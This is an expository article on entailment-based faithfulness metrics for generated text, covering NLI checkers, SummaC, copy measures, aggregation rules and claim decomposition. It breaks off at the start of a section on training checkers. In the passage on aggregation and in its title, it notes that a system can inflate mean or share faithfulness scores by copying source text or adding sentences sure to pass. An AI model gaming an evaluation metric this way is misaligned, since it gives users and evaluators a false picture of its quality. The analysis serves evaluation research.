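# Entailment-based faithfulness metrics for generated text, and why copying the source scores so well

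## What a faithfulness score measures

Many tasks for language models require output that a given text supports. An article should support its summary, and the passages a search engine retrieves should support a search assistant's answer, a setup called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Language models often write fluent sentences that the source text does not support. This error is usually called hallucination, and because human checking is slow and expensive, developers often use another model to detect it.

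An entailment-based faithfulness metric automates that search. It starts from the document or passages (the *source*) and the generated text (the *response*). A second model, the *checker*, judges whether the source supports each statement in the response, and the metric combines the verdicts into a single number, the *faithfulness score*. The share of statements that fail is the *measured hallucination rate*. To read either number, one has to know what counts as support. Take this source:

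> The Golden Gate Bridge opened to traffic in May 1937 after more than four years of construction. It joins San Francisco to Marin County, and until 1964 no suspension bridge had a longer main span.

Suppose four systems each respond with one sentence.

| | Response | Does the source support it? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Drivers first crossed the Golden Gate Bridge in May 1937, once builders had spent over four years on it. | Yes | Yes |
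| Copy | The Golden Gate Bridge opened to traffic in May 1937 after more than four years of construction. | Yes | Yes |
| False statement | The Golden Gate Bridge opened to traffic in May 1957. | No, it contradicts the source | No |
| True addition | The Golden Gate Bridge is orange. | No, the source has nothing about colour | Yes |

### Faithfulness and factuality

A response is *faithful* if the source supports what it says, whether or not that is true, and *factual* if what it says is true. The claim that the bridge is orange is factual but unfaithful. A response can be faithful but false only if the source is wrong. If a misprint in the source had changed 1937 to 1973, for example, a response that repeated 1973 would be faithful but false. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) openly accept this consequence in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. Their framework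 for human raters avoids judging truth and leaves the quality of the source to a separate evaluation.

*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) formally distinguishes faithfulness from factuality. A faithfulness criterion marks a claim as hallucinated if a reference text R contradicts it or doesn't give sufficient evidence for it. A factual criterion marks it only if R contradicts it or if it is a specific claim that is untrue. The two criteria agree about a correct answer, a wrong one, and a correct answer with a false detail attached, but disagree about a correct answer with a true detail that R lacks.

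A checker that sees only the source cannot settle that last case. If a fifth system had written that the bridge is green, the checker would have had no evidence for that either, just as it had none for orange. Valjakka and colleagues measured the effect of overlooking this. They had human annotators label 900 answers to general-knowledge questions for truth, then compared those labels with automatic ones based on short reference answers. The labelling methods closest to strict faithfulness erred mostly by raising false alarms. For most combinations of judging model and answering model, agreement with the humans improved when the instructions described factual correctness instead of faithfulness. The researchers do not present this as an objection to faithfulness in general, which they write is often the intended target for summaries and RAG answers.

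True additions are common in human writing too. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) asked three annotators to mark unsupported words in one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. Each article had four summaries by machines and one by the journalist. The researchers counted a summary as hallucinated if all three annotators had marked at least one word in it. By this measure, between 73% and 79% of each system's summaries were hallucinated, as were 77% of the journalists' summaries, which the researchers presumed to be true. Much of this is due to the dataset, which uses each article's introductory sentence as its reference summary. That sentence often contains details that the rest of the article doesn't repeat. For example, the journalist's summary of one article on the London mayoral race includes "2016", but the rest of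 the article never gives the year of the election.

In the best of the four systems, 73.1% of summaries were unfaithful, and the annotators judged only about one in nine of those to be factual (7.8% of all summaries). Current systems are far stronger, so these rates are of historical interest, but the journalists' figure still shows that unsupported text is not necessarily wrong. Maynez and colleagues also tested an entailment model against the human labels. Its scores correlated at 0.43 with faithfulness and 0.26 with factuality, where 1 is perfect agreement in ranking, so it tracked faithfulness better than factuality, but neither closely.

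Maynez and colleagues think that a summary may draw on background knowledge if the result is better and still factual, but they report no consensus among researchers. Their position is reasonable for a sports report that needs some colour. However, accepting true additions while rejecting false ones requires a second check against the world, which an entailment metric does not include.

Papers define *intrinsic* and *extrinsic* hallucination differently. Maynez and colleagues call a hallucination intrinsic if it misrepresents material from the source and extrinsic if it adds material from elsewhere, so the orange bridge is extrinsic. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines intrinsic hallucination as anything inconsistent with the input, including content that the input merely fails to support, and extrinsic hallucination as content inconsistent with the model's training data.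 Under these definitions, the orange bridge in a summary would be intrinsic. The plainer terms *contradiction* and *unsupported addition* avoid this ambiguity.

### Natural language inference

Checkers of this kind are trained on natural language inference (NLI), which older work calls recognising textual entailment. An NLI model takes two texts, a *premise* and a *hypothesis*, and assigns one of three labels. *Entailment* means that the hypothesis follows from the premise, *contradiction* means that it conflicts with the premise, and *neutral* means that it does neither.

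The dataset that made it practical to train neural networks on this task came from Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. They showed crowd workers a photo caption without the photo and asked for one new sentence per label, which gave them about 570,000 pairs. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", their instructions offered these examples:

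- entailment: "There are animals outdoors."
- neutral: "Some puppies are running to catch a stick."
- contradiction: "The pets are sitting on a couch."

A faithfulness metric treats the source as the premise and a statement from the response as the hypothesis. It labels the paraphrase and the copy of the bridge text as entailment, the date of 1957 as contradiction, and the orange paint as neutral. Most scores then pass entailment and fail both other labels, so a system loses as much for a wrong date as for a correct colour that the source doesn't mention.

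Calling two texts contradictory assumes that they are about the same thing. Bowman and colleagues give the example of one sentence about a boat that sank in the Pacific and another about a boat that sank in the Atlantic. The sentences conflict only if they refer to the same boat. The assumption is usually safe for a summary and its article, but less safe when the source is a set of retrieved passages about several similar events.

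### Entailment and support

In linguistics, sentence A entails sentence B if B is true in every situation in which A is true. NLI annotators apply a looser standard. *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (Poliak, 2020) reprints the guidelines of the early shared tasks, which told annotators to accept inferences that are "very probable (but not completely certain)" and to assume common knowledge, such as the fact that a country's president is also its citizen. In one example, a text places a man's office in Century City, and the guidelines tell annotators to disregard the possibility that he works somewhere else. MultiNLI, a later dataset, labels a hypothesis about "a lovely $65k" as entailed by a premise in which tax records show earnings of around $65,000.

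Even the paraphrase of the bridge text fails the strict standard. A bridge that opened to traffic in May 1937 may well have carried the builders' lorries before then, in which case drivers did not first cross it in May. The looser standard accepts the paraphrase because hardly any reader would object to it. According to *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025), NLI was originally meant to model what a reasonable, attentive and informed person would infer. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) calls this "entailment by democracy" and objects that a record of what people infer gives no basis for deciding whether an inference is correct.

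Annotators do not always agree on the labels. Bowman and colleagues had four further annotators label about 57,000 of their pairs. At least three of the five labels matched in 98% of cases, but all five matched in only 58%. Agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect, was 0.77 for contradiction, 0.72 for entailment and 0.60 for neutral. The lower agreement on neutral is a problem for a faithfulness score, which relies on the distinction between entailment and neutral to separate supported statements from unsupported additions.

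In *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, Jiang and de Marneffe (2022) studied premise-hypothesis pairs that 100 people had labelled. They drew the pairs from items on which earlier annotators had split three to two, so disagreement this frequent is not typical of the whole dataset. In one pair, the premise gives the share of a hospital company's beds that lie empty, and the hypothesis repeats the figure and adds "said the report". The premise mentions no report, yet 97 of the 100 annotators chose entailment. In another, a speaker calls something absurd and Sir James nods. The hypothesis is that Sir James thinks it absurd, and 63 chose entailment and 35 neutral. When a hypothesis added that windsurfing equipment was for hire "all year round", only 7 chose entailment. Jiang and de Marneffe suggest that readers overlook an addition when it is not the main point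 of the sentence. This matters for faithfulness scores because a model trained on such labels may learn to accept summaries that invent details like "said the report".

Some annotation instructions are stricter. Under the guidelines in *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks* (2026), written for a Hebrew dataset, annotators label a paraphrase as entailed however different its wording, but label a plausible unstated detail as neutral. Rashkin and colleagues built a similar standard for judging generated text. Their raters ask whether one could truthfully say "according to the source", followed by the statement, without assuming anything beyond the text. A statement fails if it changes even a slight detail.

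This strictness still leaves room for reasoning. In one example, the source gives George Harrison's date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the release of his first solo album in November 1968. The statement that he was 25 at the time passes, although the source never gives his age. In a harder example, the source lists the running times of three films, 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the statement is that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the rater also has to know that these three films make up the trilogy, and not all raters will.

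*The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) separately labels summary sentences that the source alone does not imply but that the source and world knowledge together do. In one example, the article says that the golfer Jack Nicklaus wears and collects green jackets, and the summary says that he won the Masters Tournament six times. Anyone who follows golf will see the same fact in both. Across 2,044 summary sentences, about 9% fell into this grey zone on average over the models tested. Clear hallucinations made up about 6% of sentences for one of those models, GPT-5. The two figures have different bases, so they should not be added, but they are similar in size. A scorer's policy on outside knowledge can therefore change the measured hallucination rate about as much as real errors do.

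The grey zone is also broader than the golf example suggests. Formally, it includes any sentence that the source and world knowledge together imply, even if the source contributes nothing. The orange bridge example would qualify, although it adds a fact that doesn't depend on the article, whereas the mention of six Masters titles interprets something the article contains. A careful evaluation would treat the two differently.

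When an NLI-trained checker labels a statement "supported", it predicts that people like those who annotated its training data would accept the statement based on the source. This does not prove that the statement follows from the source, much less that it is true.

### A score for what was said

In the version that Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, use, the checker returns a probability that the source supports a sentence, the sentence passes if this reaches a threshold (they use one half), and the score is

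faithfulness score = supported sentences ÷ all sentences in the response.

Other metrics split the response or combine the verdicts differently, but the denominator always comes from the response. In information retrieval terms, this makes the score a *precision*, the share of returned items that are correct. Its counterpart, recall, is the share of all correct items that the system returned. For generated text, this can be called *fact recall*, the share of the relevant facts in the source that the response states.

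The bridge text contains four facts: the opening date, the length of construction, the two ends and the record span. A response consisting only of "The bridge opened in May 1937" has a faithfulness score of 1 and a fact recall of 0.25. A response with one correct sentence for each fact, plus a true sentence about the orange paint, which the text doesn't mention, has a fact recall of 1 and a faithfulness score of 0.8. The second response ranks lower on faithfulness even though it includes four times as many facts from the source and everything in it is true. At the extreme, as *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) points out, a model that refuses every question achieves perfect faithfulness.

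Entailment metrics miss omissions because they test only whether the response follows from the source, not whether the response keeps the source's content. Human raters can catch some omissions. Rashkin and colleagues required their raters to reject a statement that misled because important context was missing, so an omission counted against a response only when it distorted something the response contained.

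### Measuring how much a response copies

The paraphrase and the copy of the bridge text receive the same verdict, though only one of the two systems reworded the source. Researchers call a response *extractive* if it consists largely of text taken from the source and *abstractive* if it uses new words. A faithfulness score does not measure this difference. *Faithful or Extractive?* (Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues, 2021) found that scores tend to rise with copying, so a faithfulness score needs to be reported with a measure of copying.

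*Newsroom* (Grusky, Naaman and Artzi, 2018), a dataset of 1.3 million news articles with summaries, introduced the two standard measures and used them to compare the house styles of 38 publishers. Both measures start by finding the fragments that the response shares with the source. The procedure starts at the first word of the response, finds the longest run of words from there that also occurs in the source, marks that run as a fragment, and continues after it. If a word does not occur in the source, the procedure marks it as new and moves to the next word. A fragment can be a single word.

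The sentence "The bridge opened to traffic in May 1937, and crowds walked across" has 12 words. If we ignore capitals and punctuation, it shares three fragments with the source: "the" (1 word), "bridge opened to traffic in May 1937" (7 words) and "and" (1 word). The last three words are new.

*Coverage* is the summed length of the fragments divided by the length of the response:

coverage = (1 + 7 + 1) ÷ 12 = 0.75

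*Density* squares each length before summing:

density = (1² + 7² + 1²) ÷ 12 = 51 ÷ 12 = 4.25

Density is an average over all words of the response, where each copied word counts as the length of the fragment it belongs to and each new word counts as zero. A fragment of n words therefore adds n² to the total, which gives long fragments more weight. Ladhak and colleagues describe density more briefly as the average length of the copied spans, which is easy to misread. In Grusky and colleagues' worked example, a 10-word summary has copied fragments of 3 and 4 words. The average fragment is 3.5 words long, but the density is (9 + 16) ÷ 10 = 2.5.

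Pham and colleagues need a yes-or-no verdict for each sentence, so they count only word-for-word matches of at least five words. They label a sentence *copied* if these matches cover at least half of its words, and *authored* otherwise. In the example, only the seven-word fragment is long enough, so the share is 7 ÷ 12 = 0.58 and the sentence counts as copied.

We can compare the sentence with the copy and the paraphrase from the beginning, and with a scrambled sentence made only of words from the source, "Marin County opened the San Francisco bridge to traffic in 1964."

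| Sentence | Words | Coverage | Density | Share in matches of 5+ words | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 17 | 1.00 | 17.00 | 1.00 | copied |
| Crowds walked across | 12 | 0.75 | 4.25 | 0.58 | copied |
| Scrambled | 11 | 1.00 | 1.91 | 0.00 | authored |
| Paraphrase | 19 | 0.58 | 1.63 | 0.00 | authored |

The scrambled sentence and the copy have the same coverage. Grusky and colleagues added density because source words in a new order can convey ideas that the source does not contain. A fully copied response has a density equal to its length, so a long copy scores as more extractive than a short one, and densities are hard to compare between systems whose responses differ in length. Coverage also contains a good deal of noise because almost any two English texts share words like "the" and "and". The five-word minimum removes most of that noise but introduces two arbitrary cut-offs.

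None of these numbers measures whether the source supports a sentence. The sentence about the crowds counts as copied although the source doesn't mention any, and the scrambled sentence has perfect coverage even though its date is wrong. The measures also compare only wording, so replacing every fourth word of a source sentence with a synonym leaves no match longer than three words. Pham and colleagues acknowledge that their test counts such a close paraphrase as authored.

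## Computing the score from sentence-level entailment

The most direct way to compute a faithfulness score is to give an NLI model the whole source as the premise and the whole response as the hypothesis, and report the probability of entailment. The first researchers to apply ready-made NLI models to summaries got poor results with both whole documents and single sentences.

Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019), in *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, used entailment to choose between candidate summaries. A summarisation system normally considers many candidates and outputs the most probable one. Falke and colleagues instead ranked the candidates by how strongly the article entailed them, then asked crowd workers whether the top-ranked summaries were correct. On 100 news articles, the share of incorrect summaries rose from 26% to 29%. Reranking replaced an incorrect summary with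 a correct one 11 times and did the reverse 14 times. That difference is too small to show that reranking does harm, but reranking didn't help.

In an earlier trial, the results depended heavily on the NLI model. The trial used 107 articles, each with at least one correct and one incorrect candidate summary. The original ranking put an incorrect summary first for 42.1% of the articles. Reranking with the worst of five NLI models raised this to 51.4%, and reranking with the best, a version of the language model BERT, lowered it to 28.0%. The researchers did not have the BERT version for the test on 100 articles, so they used a weaker model.

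Even BERT made obvious errors. One article reported that a house built for a former Australian prime minister had opened for inspection a day after his death. A generated summary said that "the home was built for inspection, just a day after his sudden passing", and all five models gave this sentence an entailment probability of at least 96%.

Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, used the entire article as the premise instead. They rejected comparing single sentences because a summary sentence can combine several parts of an article and because pronouns link an article's sentences. On 503 summary sentences, BERT reached 51.5% accuracy after training on the NLI dataset MultiNLI and 52.1% after training on a fact-checking dataset, where guessing would score 50%.

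### SummaC and the matrix of sentence pairs

Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2022), in *SummaC*, attributed the failures to the size of the texts. NLI datasets consist mostly of sentence pairs, and in pilot experiments, models trained on them failed on documents of 50 sentences or more. In one example, the source has four sentences and the summary has three, but the source does not support the summary's last sentence. A competitive NLI model given both full texts returned an entailment probability of 0.91.

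Their alternative has five steps:

1. Split the response into sentences.
2. Split the source into sentences.
3. Run the NLI model on every pair, with the source sentence as the premise and the response sentence as the hypothesis, and record the probability of entailment.
4. For each response sentence, keep the highest probability that any source sentence gave it.
5. Combine these values into one score.

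For the example, step 3 gives this matrix, where D1 to D4 are the source sentences and S1 to S3 the summary sentences:

| | S1 | S2 | S3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| D2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| D3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| D4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Highest | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

D2 supports S1, D3 supports S2, and nothing supports S3. The simpler of the two SummaC methods, SummaC-ZS, takes the mean of the bottom row, which is (0.98 + 0.99 + 0.04) ÷ 3 = 0.67. Without S3, the mean would be 0.985.

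Step 4 uses the maximum because one source sentence is enough to support a summary sentence. An average over the column would give S1 only 0.36, although D2 supports it almost perfectly, and every irrelevant sentence in the source would lower the value further. When Laban and colleagues tried the average, *balanced accuracy* on their benchmark of six summary datasets fell from 72.1% to 62.8%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of consistent summaries that the method accepts and the share of inconsistent ones that it rejects, so random guessing scores 50%.

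Using whole documents as the unit of comparison is only part of the problem. Falke and colleagues had already compared single sentences with the same formula as SummaC-ZS, taking the maximum score over the source sentences for each summary sentence and then averaging over the summary. Their result must therefore have a cause other than text length, and the weakness of their models can explain it. Laban and colleagues ran one of the same model types through their own procedure and got 56.9%.

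Their comparison of text sizes points the same way. It includes one NLI model trained on MultiNLI alone and another trained on MultiNLI and VitaminC, a dataset that pairs Wikipedia claims with contrasting evidence. These are the balanced accuracies, in percent, with SummaC-ZS:

| Source unit | Response unit | MultiNLI | MultiNLI and VitaminC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole text | Whole text | 56.4 | 72.1 |
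| Whole text | Sentence | 57.4 | 73.1 |
| Paragraph | Sentence | 65.2 | 72.6 |
| Two sentences | Sentence | 71.2 | 72.5 |
| Sentence | Sentence | 70.3 | 72.1 |

Splitting both texts raises the first model's score by 14 points and leaves the second's unchanged. The small differences in the last column mean little, because the decision thresholds behind the published SummaC-ZS results came from the test data. Glover, Fancellu and colleagues (2022) learned this from Laban and colleagues, and report in *Revisiting text decomposition methods for NLI-based factuality scoring of summaries* that they could not reproduce those results. The choice of thresholds is much less likely to explain a gap of 14 points.

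Laban and colleagues also worried that a maximum depends on a single probability, which may be wrong, so their second method, SummaC-Conv, uses the whole column. It counts how many of the column's values fall into each of several equal-width bins. With five bins, the column for S1 becomes the counts 2, 0, 1, 0, 1, and the column for S3 becomes 4, 0, 0, 0, 0. A convolution layer, which here amounts to one learned weight per bin, turns the counts into a score for the sentence, and the method averages the sentence scores. The actual method uses 50 bins, and they fitted its weights on 10,000 artificial examples. It reached 74.4%, five points above the best earlier method.

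The convolution's advantage did not carry over to other data. On LLM-AggreFact, a later benchmark introduced in *MiniCheck* (2024), the plain maximum scored 67.9% and the convolution 62.1%. *Fine-Grained Natural Language Inference Based Faithfulness Evaluation for Diverse Summarisation Tasks* (Zhang, Xu and Perez-Beltrachini, 2024) found the same order across seven summarisation tasks. One likely reason is that the counts grow with the length of the source. A source of 200 sentences puts far more values into the lowest bin than one of 30, so weights fitted on short news articles may not suit longer sources.

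### Mean, minimum or share

Step 5 can combine the sentence values in several ways. The table applies three rules to the SummaC example:

| Rule | All three sentences | Without S3 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.67 | 0.985 |
| Minimum | 0.04 | 0.98 |
| Share of sentences at 0.5 or above | 0.67 | 1.00 |

The mean and the share agree here because every value is close to 0 or 1, which is typical of current checkers. They differ when the checker is unsure. Three sentences at 0.55 have a mean of 0.55 and a share of 1, while three at 0.45 have a mean of 0.45 and a share of 0. The mean retains this uncertainty but is hard to interpret. Glover and colleagues note that NLI models' probabilities are generally not well calibrated, so 0.55 need not mean a 55% chance of support. The share is easier to explain but depends on an arbitrary threshold.

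Under the minimum, one unsupported sentence makes the whole response unfaithful. This strict rule penalizes long responses even when they are fully supported. If a checker wrongly rejects 5% of supported sentences and its errors are independent, a fully supported response of three sentences passes with probability 0.95³ ≈ 0.86, but one of fifteen sentences passes with probability 0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.46. The mean and the share are instead too lenient on long responses, because one invented sentence among fifteen lowers an otherwise perfect score only to about 0.93. A system can then raise the score by adding sentences that are sure to pass, such as copied ones.

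Response length also matters when evaluating a whole system rather than a single response. If one response has only one sentence, which is supported, and another has ten sentences, five of them supported, averaging the two scores gives (1 + 0.5) ÷ 2 = 0.75, while pooling the sentences gives 6 ÷ 11 ≈ 0.55. Pooling gives longer responses more weight because it counts every sentence equally, whereas averaging counts every response equally. A published rate is therefore ambiguous unless it comes with the method used to calculate it.

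In tests by Laban and colleagues, the mean agreed with human labels better than the minimum did, scoring 72.1% against 68.8%. This may not be a good reason to choose the mean, because human labels may themselves follow something closer to a mean. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, studied four benchmarks in which people had given each summary a single label, faithful or unfaithful. They had five language models judge every sentence, then compared the mean and the minimum of those judgements with the human label. The mean correlated better with the human label for all five models on two benchmarks, and for three of the five on the other two.

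A minimum is also more sensitive to mistakes by the judging model, which could produce the same pattern. The researchers checked the models against their own annotation of 492 sentences and found error rates between 10% and 29%, too low to explain the result under their mathematical model. They also looked at summaries that people had labelled faithful although all five models rejected at least one sentence. Of the 78 rejected sentences they reviewed, 61 were unfaithful. People had apparently accepted summaries that were mostly right.

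The rule that agrees best with such labels is therefore not necessarily the best at detecting errors. The choice of rule has to depend on what the score is for. Someone deciding whether to publish a medical summary needs to know if anything in it is unsupported. The minimum sentence score can show this, but a list of the failing sentences is better. The share of sentences that fail is more useful for comparing two systems, where the question is usually how often each one makes errors.

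### Sentences or claims

A sentence can contain several facts, and a single verdict doesn't show which of them are unsupported. *MiniCheck* gives an example about flight delays. The summary sentence says that some airlines consider weather and labour problems beyond their control, but that experts disagree. It contains four facts: what the airlines say about weather, what they say about labour, and the experts' disagreement on each. In the source, the expert accepts the excuse about weather and rejects the one about labour, so one of the four facts, the experts' disagreement about weather, is unsupported.

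This response scores 0 out of 1 when the unit is the sentence and 3 out of 4 when the unit is the single fact, usually called an *atomic claim*. Scores from the two kinds of metric are therefore not comparable, even for the same response and source. A metric can check claims and still report on sentences by giving each sentence the lowest score among its claims.

*FENICE* (Scirè, Ghonim and Navigli, 2024) evaluates a summary claim by claim. A language model, either GPT-3.5 or a small model trained to imitate it, lists the summary's claims. An NLI model then scores each claim, and the final score is the mean of these scores. The result is easier to inspect because a user can see which claim failed and which source sentence came closest to supporting it.

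Language models extract claims well. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers checked 410 claims extracted from 15 responses by hand. All but one matched the response, 397 made sense on their own, and the extraction missed only three claims. But a list of accurate claims can still lose information. If a response says that a bridge closed because of high winds, the claims "the bridge closed" and "there were high winds" may both pass even if the source gives a different reason for the closure. The annotation guidelines in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) address this by requiring claims to preserve any causal, temporal, comparative or conditional relationship, and any attribution.

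Splitting sentences into claims has not made checkers reliably more accurate. In the *MiniCheck* experiments, it raised GPT-4's score from 75.3% to 75.6%, changed the scores of seven specialised checkers by −3.3 to +1.2 points, and made checking two to four times as expensive. Glover and colleagues got 75.1% with sentences and 71.4% with smaller units, though they derived those units using grammatical rules, not a language model.

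Zhang, Xu and Perez-Beltrachini found that the effect depends on how the summary relates to its source. In one of their examples, a summary sentence says that the airline Lufthansa has launched a new legal challenge to a pilots' strike that could cancel more than 1,000 flights. The article supports the legal challenge but not the number of flights. No source sentence scored above 0.61 for the full summary sentence, on a scale the researchers adjusted for readability. After they split the summary sentence, the part about the legal challenge scored 7.81 and the part about the flights scored 1.74.

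Across whole datasets, it helped most with scientific papers and meetings, whose summaries put a lot of information in each sentence. For CNN and Daily Mail articles, whose summaries stay close to the source's wording, it lowered the ROC-AUC from 76.2 to 73.3. *ROC-AUC* is the percentage of cases in which a randomly drawn faithful summary scores higher than a randomly drawn unfaithful one, so 50 is chance.

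Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for such mixed results in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*. They split 399 complex rumours from Twitter into 1,169 smaller claims, and annotators marked the news passages relevant to each. Splitting clearly improved a language model's verdicts when each smaller claim came with its own passage. When the researchers repeated the full evidence after every claim, splitting did not help and often hurt. Their task was to judge whether rumours were true, but the same reasoning fits faithfulness checks. SummaC-ZS, which matches each statement to its own source sentence, gained the most from splitting of any checker in the *MiniCheck* tests, though only by 1.2 points.

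Irrelevant parts can also cause errors. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that breaking numerical claims into yes-or-no questions made verification worse, mainly because some questions concerned side issues and drew the model's reasoning away from the disputed figure. *DecMetrics* (2025) warns that treating examples and hypothetical cases as factual claims can penalise a response unfairly, so it includes a test of whether each claim is verifiable.

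Some recent systems adjust how they split text into claims to suit the checker. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) argues that a fixed splitting prompt works poorly on texts that vary in how densely they present facts, and adjusts the size of the claims instead. According to *CREDENCE* (2026), the best claim size differs from one checker to another, and training the splitting model on the checker's verdicts has raised fact-checking scores by up to 6.24 points.

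Others check whole sentences without splitting them into claims. Pham and colleagues do this for a metric that has to score a very large number of responses during training. It is a sensible default when a capable checker reads the whole source. Splitting is worth the extra work when someone needs to locate the error, or when sentences are long and draw on many parts of the source.

### How much of the source to check at once

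A matrix of sentence pairs has a more basic limitation: each entry uses only one source sentence. Take this source:

> Ana joined in 2019. She left two years later.

The two source sentences together support the response "Ana left in 2021," but neither does alone. The first doesn't mention her leaving, and the second gives neither a name nor a year. An accurate NLI model should label both pairs neutral, so the highest entailment probability is low and the correct response fails. Replacing "She" with "Ana" in the second sentence doesn't help, because "Ana left two years later" still lacks the year. Splitting the response doesn't help either, since it already makes a single claim. The checker needs both source sentences in the same premise.

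Larger chunks solve this only if one chunk contains all the relevant sentences. The two-sentence blocks that Laban and colleagues tested do not overlap. One block holds sentences 1 and 2, and the next holds 3 and 4, so if the sentences about Ana were the second and third of an article, they would be in different blocks. Scirè and colleagues use overlapping windows. Their metric first checks a claim against single sentences. If the best score is below 0.8, it also checks the claim against every run of five consecutive sentences and against the whole document, and keeps the highest score.

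Even a five-sentence window often misses part of the evidence. Zhang, Xu and Perez-Beltrachini used word overlap to estimate which source sentences each summary sentence drew on. Depending on the dataset, 18% to 48% of summary sentences combined more than one source sentence, and in at least half of those cases the source sentences did not fit within a five-sentence window. In government reports, they were spread over 15 sentences or more in 64% of such cases.

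Their method, InFusE, therefore gathers sentences from anywhere in the source. It ranks them by how strongly they support the response sentence, then adds them to the premise one at a time for as long as the probability of the neutral label keeps falling. A drop means the new evidence has shifted the model's prediction toward either support or conflict. When the probability stops falling, InFusE discards the last addition and keeps the entailment score from the step before.

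The ranking also runs the NLI model in reverse, with the response sentence as the premise. If the response is "Ana joined in 2019 and left in 2021," the source sentence "Ana joined in 2019" does not entail all of it, but the response entails the source sentence, so the source sentence counts as useful partial evidence. The researchers acknowledge that the procedure can still stop too early if the next sentence in the ranking adds nothing, even though a later one would.

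InFusE averaged 65.8 ROC-AUC over the seven tasks, against 63.8 for SummaC-ZS and 58.7 for a method that used the full document. On three of the tasks, InFusE scored below 55, barely better than chance. The full-document method split documents that exceeded the model's input limit into chunks and averaged the chunks' scores. Each irrelevant chunk therefore reduced the weight of evidence found in another, just as irrelevant sentences do when an average replaces the maximum in the SummaC matrix.

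When the source fits into the model's input, checking each response sentence against the whole source can work best. Glover and colleagues scored 76.4% this way on the SummaC benchmark, compared with 75.1% for sentence pairs and 72.3% for two whole texts. However, they limited the source to 500 tokens (words or parts of words), and the benchmark consists of English news. On one of its six datasets, scores also correlated better with human ratings when the response was checked against shorter passages of the source. Splitting the response into sentences was therefore a more dependable choice than keeping the source whole.

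Large premises also save computation. Comparing a three-sentence response with a 33-sentence source takes 99 checks if each check covers one pair of sentences, but only three if each response sentence is checked against the whole source. In speed tests by Laban and colleagues, SummaC processed about 430 documents a minute, while a model that read both texts whole processed 6,200.

Newer checkers have made large premises more practical. *MiniCheck* trains its checker on artificial documents in which a fact follows only from two sentences together, as in the Ana example. However, it checks a sentence against each retrieved document separately and accepts the sentence if any one document supports it. Pham and colleagues instead give a later version of the checker, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, all the retrieved passages at once. If one passage said when Ana joined and another said how long she stayed,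 the checker could have enough evidence only if it received both together.

Taking the maximum also ignores conflicts within the source. If one retrieved passage dates an event to 1936 and another to 1937, a response with either date passes. Scirè and colleagues try to penalise conflict by subtracting the probability of contradiction from that of entailment for each pair. But their metric then keeps the highest result, so a contradicting sentence has no effect if any other sentence scores better. Glover and colleagues found that the same subtraction lowered accuracy on sentence pairs from 75.1% to 69.0%. A checker that processes all the passages together has access to the conflicting evidence, but the metric still needs a rule for handling it.

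### Resolving pronouns before checking

Names and pronouns cause problems in both the source and the generated text. In an example from Scirè and colleagues, a claim says "the aircraft" went down overnight on Monday, but the matching source sentence calls it "a small plane", and the NLI model scored the pair only 0.6. Their metric runs a coreference model, which finds expressions that refer to the same thing, over the source. It then replaces "a small plane" with "the aircraft", which the source uses elsewhere, and checks the claim again.

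On the response side, a system can rewrite each statement so that it makes sense alone, a step called *decontextualisation*. For example, "She left in 2021" becomes "Ana left in 2021." In *DnDScore* (2024), adding context in this way changed the verdict on about 19% of claims. About 16% of all claims went from unsupported to supported, and nearly half of those involved replacing a pronoun, so the checker had probably been rejecting many correct claims because they lacked context.

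*MiniCheck* found no such benefit. GPT-4 rewrote between 11% and 57% of the statements in seven datasets, yet its accuracy as a checker stayed at 75.3%, and most of the specialised checkers became slightly less accurate. This is probably because the checkers already had the relevant document. If a document is about one woman, a model can guess who "she" is. A system that must first search for evidence lacks that context, and *MiniCheck* still recommends rewriting statements for retrieval.

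A wrong guess can also hide an error. Suppose the source says Ana left in 2021 and Beth stayed, and the response reads "Beth joined in 2018. She left in 2021." Checked alone, the second sentence seems to match what the source says about Ana, but in context "she" refers to Beth, so the sentence is false. Zhang, Xu and Perez-Beltrachini found that all the methods they examined gave fairly high scores to summary sentences with errors of this kind, although the study had few examples.

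Recent systems mostly leave the rewriting to a language model. *DecMetrics* describes both this approach and dedicated coreference tools, and chooses the language model. Adding context can introduce a detail that the original sentence never stated. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) proposes testing whether the missing context would change the fact-checker's verdict. By that standard, "She left in 2021" needs no rewriting if the source mentions only Ana, but needs it if the source also mentions Beth. The paper rejects the usual practice of asking people whether a claim looks self-contained, because such judgements are subjective and hard to apply consistently.

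## Choosing an entailment checker and measuring its errors

Two checkers can give very different results on the same text, even when the rest of the procedure is identical. Much of the difference comes from their training data. Human-labelled examples of unfaithful text are expensive to collect, so most developers either use labels from a related task or create errors artificially.

### How developers train checkers

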